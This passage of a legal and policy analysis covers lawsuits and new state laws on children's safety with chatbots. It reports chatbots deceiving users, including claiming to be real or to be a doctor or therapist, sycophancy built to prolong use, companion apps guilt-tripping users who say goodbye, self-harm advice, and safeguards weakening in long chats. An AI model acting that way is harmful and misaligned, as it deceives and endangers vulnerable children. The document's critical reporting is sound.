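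The states still need to identify specific statements and show that they were misleading. A promise that a chatbot is "safe" could be puffery, and OpenAI will say that it has always admitted that its systems make mistakes. Florida alleges in its Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* that the company suppressed internal safety warnings, but the state will have to produce those warnings. If OpenAI's researchers had privately reported that long conversations weakened its safeguards while the company advertised those safeguards to parents, the states would have a case much like the one over Instagram's Take a Break reminder.

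Chatbots also give rise to a kind of deception claim that barely arose with social media, because the product itself can make false statements to a customer. Kentucky objects that Character.AI's chatbots could assure children they were real, and that some had labels such as "psychologist" and "therapist". In Pennsylvania's case, a chatbot told an investigator that assessing whether medication might help was "within my remit as a Doctor", according to AI Law Wiki's *AI & Law News for May 6, 2026* (2026).

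Character Technologies can reply that it displayed notices saying its characters were not real people. Courts usually consider the overall impression a company gives its intended customers, and a 13-year-old may believe a chatbot friend's repeated assurances over a line of small print. If a user chose the label "therapist", the company could invoke Section 230 for the label, but that defense would be less plausible for the text its model then generated in that role.

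### Unfair practices

A state can also argue, as the states did against Meta, that a product's design is unfair regardless of what the company said about it. The eight states say OpenAI made ChatGPT overly agreeable and had it simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it longer, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

Some parts of the unfairness test are easier to meet against chatbot companies than they were against Meta. Death and psychosis are plainly substantial injuries, and a teenager cannot easily avoid the effects of flattery that feels like friendship. Section 230 removed endless feeds and recommendations from the states' federal case against Meta, but it is unlikely to remove a chatbot's central features from a case.

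The test also weighs the product's benefits, which are more contested. People like a warm, encouraging chatbot, and some may be better off with one. OpenAI can also object that an order to make its chatbot less agreeable would dictate what the chatbot says. A court could more safely require the company to end conversations about suicide methods, or to restrict a child's account, than regulate the chatbot's tone.

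Some of the eight states went much further and asked for an order to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. A court order normally has to address the violation the state proved. It is hard to see how misleading parents about ChatGPT would justify restricting AI research, so this request is much less likely to succeed than the demands for changes to the product.

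### Children's data

Character.AI offered characters from children's cartoons, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). That would help a state prove that the service is directed at children and so covered by COPPA. ChatGPT has a more general audience, so a state suing OpenAI would probably have to prove that the company knew a user was under 13.

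A child may well tell a chatbot that they are 11 or in fifth grade. If the system uses that information to adjust its answers, a state would argue that the company knows the child's age. The company would reply that no employee read the message. The comparable dispute in Meta's case was over suspended accounts, and the settlement ended it before anyone decided it. A company that uses an age-prediction system would have a harder position to defend, because it would have its own estimate that the user was a child.

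Chatbot conversations are also more revealing than most of what Instagram collects. They can cover a child's mental health, family and sexuality, and a company might use them to train later models. If other courts follow Judge Gonzalez Rogers in applying COPPA to data collected before a company learned the user's age, deleting the account afterwards may not be enough. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Florida wants an order stopping OpenAI from collecting certain data from children under 13 without parental consent.

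### When the company cannot pay

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. It blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company owes more than $50 million and that Disney has made an opening bid of $20 million for its assets. Meta will pay the states more than ten times that bid in a single year.

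Bankruptcy automatically pauses most private lawsuits against a company. States can usually continue cases to enforce their laws, but they cannot collect penalties outside the bankruptcy process. Kentucky could therefore still win an order against Character Technologies, but it is unlikely to collect much money unless its claims against the founders succeed.

Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale should include privacy and safety protections. They pointed out that the company's restrictions on minors were voluntary and a buyer could remove them. Their submission was not a lawsuit or an objection to a particular sale, as Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) explains, but the states reserved the right to object later. If the states had already obtained a consent judgment, they could have enforced it against the company and argued that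 a buyer must take on the same duties.

### What the appeals courts have yet to decide

The states' deception theory relies mostly on existing law. A company that lies about a chatbot's safety breaks the same laws as one that lies about Instagram's, and courts can apply those laws without deciding whether a chatbot's output is speech or whether software is a product. The main uncertainty is whether the states can prove that a company lied.

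The design claims depend on questions that only trial judges have begun to answer. Conway's ruling doesn't bind other courts. Eric Goldman warns in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that such early victories may give plaintiffs false hope, but he also raises the possibility that lawsuits could overwhelm the AI industry. Appeals courts will probably hold that chatbot output is often speech, but that companies can still be liable for how they design products for children.

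An answer could take years, because most appeals have to wait until after trial. Since the Ninth Circuit's August ruling against Meta, companies can't use Section 230 to appeal sooner in the western states. The Florida State University case may produce the next federal ruling on speech, since the widow has already answered OpenAI's First Amendment argument, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The state lawsuits against OpenAI are in separate state courts, so judges could reach different conclusions about the same chatbot.

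### Image and video generators

The reasoning about Section 230 applies to images as well as text. When a user uploads a fake nude photograph to Instagram, the user provided it, but if a company's own AI generates the picture on request, the company helped create it. Section 230 does not protect a company that is even partly responsible for creating the material, so it will not be enough for the company to argue that the user chose the subject and gave the instructions.

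The person harmed is often someone who never used the product, such as a girl whose classmate generated a sexual image of her. She also saw no advertisement for the product, so her lawyers would have little use for deception or addiction claims. They would argue instead that the company negligently built a tool that could produce such images. Causation would be simpler than in a suicide case because the image itself is the injury.

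States have started to act on such images. California opened an investigation of xAI on January 14, 2026, over nonconsensual sexual material that people made with its chatbot Grok, and nine days later 35 attorneys general demanded stronger action from the company, according to Bloomberg Law. The First Amendment offers little protection for sexual images of real children, but it protects much of the other material these systems make, including violent or disturbing videos that show no real person. A state that objected to a feed of such videos would therefore probably have to challenge how the feed holds a child's attention, as it would with Instagram.

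## Which of the settlement's requirements would protect children who use chatbots?

Most of the settlement's rules limit how long and at what hours teenagers use Instagram and Facebook, and which features they can use. Similar rules could help a child who spends every evening with a chatbot, but they would do very little for one who asks it how to hurt herself and gets an answer, because they don't govern what a chatbot may tell a child. California and New York have passed detailed laws that govern this, but their main duties had not taken effect by early December 2026.

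### How many children confide in chatbots

Surveys consistently find that most American teenagers have used a chatbot, but their estimates of how many use one for emotional support differ. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that 12 percent of 13- to 17-year-olds had used one for emotional support and 16 percent for casual conversation. Nearly a third of the 1,458 teenagers Pew surveyed in autumn 2025 used chatbots every day, according to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*.

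Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) gives a much higher figure. In its March 2026 survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, 37 percent of those who used AI had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, which is about 32 percent of all the children surveyed. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports on a survey of 5,500 students by the JED Foundation, a mental health group. Nearly two-thirds of the students used chatbots for schoolwork and also used them as companions or when they were stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed.

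The surveys asked different questions, which probably explains much of the difference in their results. A teenager who asks ChatGPT whether one bad chemistry test will ruin her grades might count as stressed in JED's survey but not say she was seeking emotional support in Pew's. JED also recruited students through 21 schools and school districts that work with it, so those students may not be typical.

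Young people can have both an AI companion and friends. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people around the world, 33 percent said they had an AI companion, and about 93 percent had at least one strong friendship in person (Slashdot, *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026).

### Harm from long use and harm from one reply

The evidence on long use, like the early evidence on social media, includes many correlations and few experiments. In Common Sense Media's survey, 54 percent of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33 percent of those who used it less than once a month or never. Of the daily users, 42 percent said a month without AI would be hard. In JED's survey, students who turned to AI when distressed reported worse mental health and more past suicidal thoughts and attempts. Kayla Anderson, who led that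 research, told NPR that the data could not show whether AI use contributed to the distress or distressed students were more likely to turn to AI.

Cathy Fang and colleagues, from MIT and OpenAI, ran a four-week experiment on 981 adults in 2025. People who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers randomly assigned only the type of conversation, and participants chose how long to chat, so the study doesn't prove that the extra time caused these outcomes.

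Some companion apps try to prolong conversations. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School found in 2025 that popular companion apps answered more than a third of users' goodbyes with emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving.

A single conversation can also be dangerous because of what the chatbot says. In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, opened ChatGPT accounts for three fictional 13-year-olds. One got advice about self-harm within two minutes. The group also repeatedly sent 60 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs to the model behind ChatGPT, and judged 53 percent of the 1,200 replies harmful.

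Researchers for ParentsTogether Action, another advocacy group, spent 50 hours talking to Character.AI's characters through accounts registered to children. They recorded 669 harmful interactions, or one every four and a half minutes, and classified 296 of them as grooming or sexual exploitation. Ryan Brewster and colleagues tested 25 chatbots with messages from simulated teenagers in health crises, including suicidal thoughts and sexual assault. General-purpose assistants responded appropriately in about four-fifths of cases, while companion chatbots did so in about a fifth.

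The advocacy groups were looking for failures, and companies have changed their models since 2025, so these rates do not describe an ordinary child's experience today. In Common Sense Media's survey, which is a better guide, 17 percent of the children who had used chatbots said one had shown or told them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for someone their age. Only a third of those children told a trusted adult.

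The two kinds of harm can also combine. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could weaken as a conversation grew longer. A chatbot might at first give a suicidal teenager the number of a crisis line, then produce a harmful answer hundreds of messages later.

### How each requirement would work on a chatbot

| Settlement requirement | Does it suit a chatbot? | What would have to change | What it would miss |
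|---|---|---|---|
| Age assurance | Yes | It must cover people who chat without an account | Teenagers it mistakes for adults |
| Two-hour daily limit | Partly | Schoolwork needs an exemption, and single conversations need a limit too | A dangerous reply early in a conversation |
| Overnight block | Partly | Crisis help must stay open | Dangerous replies during the day |
| Muted notifications | Partly | The rule must also cover attempts to prolong a chat | Children who open the app without a prompt |
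| Alerts to parents | Yes, with risks | Alerts must depend on conversations as well as search terms | Children with no linked parent |
| Choice of a non-personalized feed | Partly | The equivalent is turning off the chatbot's memory | Flattery and bad advice within one chat |
| Independent auditor | Yes | The auditor must test replies as well as settings | Dangers that nobody thought to test |

A two-hour limit would not protect a child from a chatbot's harmful replies within those two hours. If a 15-year-old writes in the fifth minute that she plans to kill herself, and the chatbot helps her plan, the limit still leaves 115 minutes for more bad advice. At the rate in ParentsTogether's test, two hours would be long enough for about 27 harmful interactions.

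If she writes the same message at 1 a.m., an overnight block would prevent a harmful reply but also a helpful one. Michael Perlis and colleagues found in 2016 that Americans killed themselves between midnight and 6 a.m. about 3.6 times as often as the number of people awake would predict. Instagram's block covers the same hours. A safer rule would close role-play and ordinary chat overnight but keep a screen that connects the child to a crisis line. It would also require the chatbot to offer that connection before cutting off a child in crisis.

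A daily limit is still reasonable for companion chatbots, because long use is part of what makes them risky. It suits general-purpose chatbots less well, because 85 percent of the children who use AI get help from it with schoolwork. A company could exempt a homework mode, but the exemption would be easy to abuse unless that mode were restricted to schoolwork. Limiting the length of each conversation might protect children more than limiting their daily use, because a child who reaches the daily limit can return to the same long conversation the next day.

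Alerts could inform parents who don't know that their children discuss mental health with chatbots. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), which surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21, suggests that many seek mental health advice from chatbots without their parents' knowledge. But some have reasons for keeping it private. In a survey of more than 1,300 people aged 13 to 24 by The Jed Foundation and the research company Surgo Health, 12 percent had used AI for their mental health, and 65 percent of those users turned to it because they had no one they trusted to confide in. Some will stop mentioning suicide to a chatbot if they expect it to alert their parents.

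False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose that 1,500 of 1 million teenagers showed signs of suicidal planning, the same share as OpenAI estimated for its weekly users. A detector that caught 90 percent of them and wrongly flagged 1 percent of everyone else would send about 11,300 alerts, and only 12 percent would be correct. A company can have staff check each alert before sending it, but that delays the alert when a child may be in immediate danger.

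An auditor would also have to test chatbots differently. One test can show whether Instagram opens at 2 a.m., but a chatbot can answer the same question safely nine times and dangerously the tenth. The auditor would need to run each test many times, including at the end of long conversations, and repeat the tests whenever the company released a new model, because annual checks would come too late.

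### Rules for what a chatbot may say

California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires every operator to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI, suggest a break every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). New York's first such law, in force since November 2025, requires companion chatbots to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users to crisis services (Flack Broadcasting, *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*).

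Both states passed much stricter laws in autumn 2026. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on September 10, and New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on October 28. The table compares the two laws, using the text of California's in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) and the account of New York's in Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026).

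| | California's Adam's Law | New York's S9051B |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis response | Refer the child to a crisis service; if the threat is imminent, alert a linked parent or offer a direct connection to a crisis line | No output that promotes suicide or self-harm; the 2025 law covers referrals |
| Romance and sex | Reasonable measures against simulated romantic interest and sexual material | No sexually explicit output and no claim of a personal relationship |
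| Disclosure | Repeated notices that the child is talking to an AI | No suggestion that the chatbot is human, alive or has feelings |
| Simulated attachment | Reasonable measures against excessive praise, claims of a special bond, and encouraging emotional reliance | No flattery, emotional appeals or personal opinions |
| Memory | Off by default | No use of health or personal information from earlier sessions or more than 12 hours old |
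| Time | One hour per session and two hours a day by default | No limit |
| Testing | Risk assessment before release, and later audits | No requirement |
| Penalties | Up to $5,000 per affected child, or $15,000 if intentional | Up to $25,000 per violation |
| Private lawsuits | Yes, for actual harm | No |

California adopted several of the same remedies as the Meta settlement, including a default two-hour limit that only a parent can change, disabled push notifications and an independent audit, but it has no overnight block. Its time limits include no stated exception for a child in crisis, so a company should make sure its crisis help still works after a child reaches the limit.

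Both laws probably reach beyond apps sold as companions. California's law covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Eichen and Leong think this is likely to include some general-purpose chatbots. New York's law exempts a customer service or research tool only if it cannot respond on other topics. The broader reach matters because 69 percent of the young people in JED and Surgo's survey who used AI for their mental health used tools not designed for that purpose.

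Companies could comply with California's age rule partly by relying on the age someone entered when setting up a phone, which operating systems will have to pass to apps. On the web, where that information may not be available, the company must use a stronger method or apply the children's protections to everyone. New York goes further by barring the listed features for any user whose age the company has not checked. The company must offer more than one way to check age, and at least one must either not depend on a government ID or let the user stay anonymous to the company.

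The memory rules are meant to limit children's attachment to chatbots, since a chatbot that remembers a child's secrets can seem like a close friend. But they can conflict with crisis response. If a chatbot forgets what a boy said about suicide yesterday, it may miss the danger in what he says today. California allows companies to keep using information necessary for the child's safety. Bot Mutiny's summary of New York's rule mentions no such exception.

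California's Adam's Law would also avoid part of the dispute in the Meta case over what counts as one violation, because it bases penalties on the number of children affected. A negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could bring a penalty of up to $50 million. A court would still have to decide what "affected" means.

The audits are a weaker part of the law. They don't have to start until 2029 for existing chatbots, and the company chooses and pays its own auditor, whereas the states have a say in choosing Meta's. The public will get only a summary. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032, even though a small company can run a dangerous chatbot as easily as a large one. The exemption would almost certainly cover a company the size of Character Technologies.

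California will also have a six-month gap in 2027, because Adam's Law removes SB 243's special protections for minors on January 1 and most of the replacements don't start until July 1. During the gap, the state will still require crisis protocols and a notice wherever a chatbot might be mistaken for a human, but companies will no longer have to remind children to take breaks or meet SB 243's specific duty on sexual content. New York's law also takes effect on January 1, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), although Bot Mutiny found one news report that gave June 1.

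### The case against copying social media rules

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Alex Ambrose (2026) of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation argues that many chatbot bills borrow social media remedies that don't work, such as age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans. Ambrose prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms. The criticism is fair for a daily limit on a homework tool but less persuasive for age checks, because parental controls depend on them too.

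The Business Council of New York State said the state's bill would "effectively ban minors" from essential tools, Bloomberg Government reported in *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. A company might find it easier to exclude teenagers than to guarantee that a chatbot never flatters them or offers an opinion. California asks for "reasonable measures" against similar behavior, which is more realistic because nobody can fully predict a chatbot's replies.

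New York's list is also more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, because a ban on opinions and flattery directly restricts the content of chatbot replies. If a court treated those replies as speech, the ban would probably face strict scrutiny.

Other states are following with their own versions. Legislators introduced nearly 100 bills specifically about chatbots in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Colorado's new law requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service, and Eichen and Leong expect largely the same methods to satisfy both that law and California's.

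### What the federal government might do

In October 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. As introduced, it would also make chatbot companies verify every user's age and regularly remind users that they are talking to an AI. A ban would address romantic role-play and dependence on companion apps more completely than any time limit. But children could still confide in general-purpose chatbots, so Congress would also need rules for how chatbots respond to users in crisis.

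Other senators have proposed to regulate chatbots for minors without banning them. A July 2026 bill from Andy Kim and Jon Husted would require parental safeguards and prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children (News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026). In June, John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, a broader framework covering safety, privacy and parental control (Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). Mullin argues in EFF's *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (2026) that another proposal, the CHATBOT Act, would impose one model of parenting on every family.

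Congress could also weaken the state laws. A Senate draft from September 2026 would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but it would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The effect on children would depend on the wording, because a duty of care aimed at catastrophic risks would be a poor substitute for California's rules on crisis response and romance.

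Levy reports that President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but said his proposal for a national law should leave state child safety protections alone. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so companies must still prepare for the rules in California and New York unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them.

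The FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered Google's parent company Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test these chatbots for harm to children, limit children's use, and make money from users' attention. The FTC can demand internal information in such a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The answers could help legislators decide which safeguards work, but the inquiry does not require any company to change its product.

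### What the companies have changed

OpenAI's parental controls, introduced in September 2025, let a parent link accounts, set quiet hours, and turn off memory, voice and image generation. Parents can also receive an alert if OpenAI's system and human reviewers detect signs that a teenager may be in serious danger. In January 2026 OpenAI began predicting which ChatGPT users were under 18 and giving them a more restricted version. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the prediction system had at one point mistaken about 12 percent of minors for adults, roughly the error rate that the settlement allows for Meta's methods in their first year.

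Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post tested the parental controls soon after their release and got around them in about five minutes by logging out and opening a new account. When he discussed self-harm on a linked teen account, the alert took about 24 hours to reach the parent. This was one journalist's test of an early version, but a day is far too long for an alert about a child in immediate danger.

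Character.AI made the largest change when it ended open-ended chats for minors in November 2025, after limiting those chats to two hours a day. The company evidently did not think a two-hour limit was enough. The ban removes most of the risk that a child will grow attached to a character, but it works only if Character.AI correctly identifies which users are minors.

Meta has treated its AI characters differently from its general assistant, Meta AI. In 2025 Meta said it would let parents block AI characters on Instagram, The Atlanta Voice reported. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters while it built a new version. Teenagers could still use Meta AI, so they could still get a bad reply from it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, does not allow users under 18, but it too has to detect those who sign up anyway.

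In November 2025, Common Sense Media and Stanford University's Brainstorm lab published a broader test of how ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI respond to teenagers' mental health problems. They used teen accounts where the companies offered them. The chatbots often responded well to a single, explicit statement about suicide or self-harm. They did worse in longer conversations, where the simulated teenagers gradually revealed signs of psychosis, eating disorders and other conditions. A company's chatbot could therefore pass a test made up of single alarming messages and still respond badly to children who talk to it at length.
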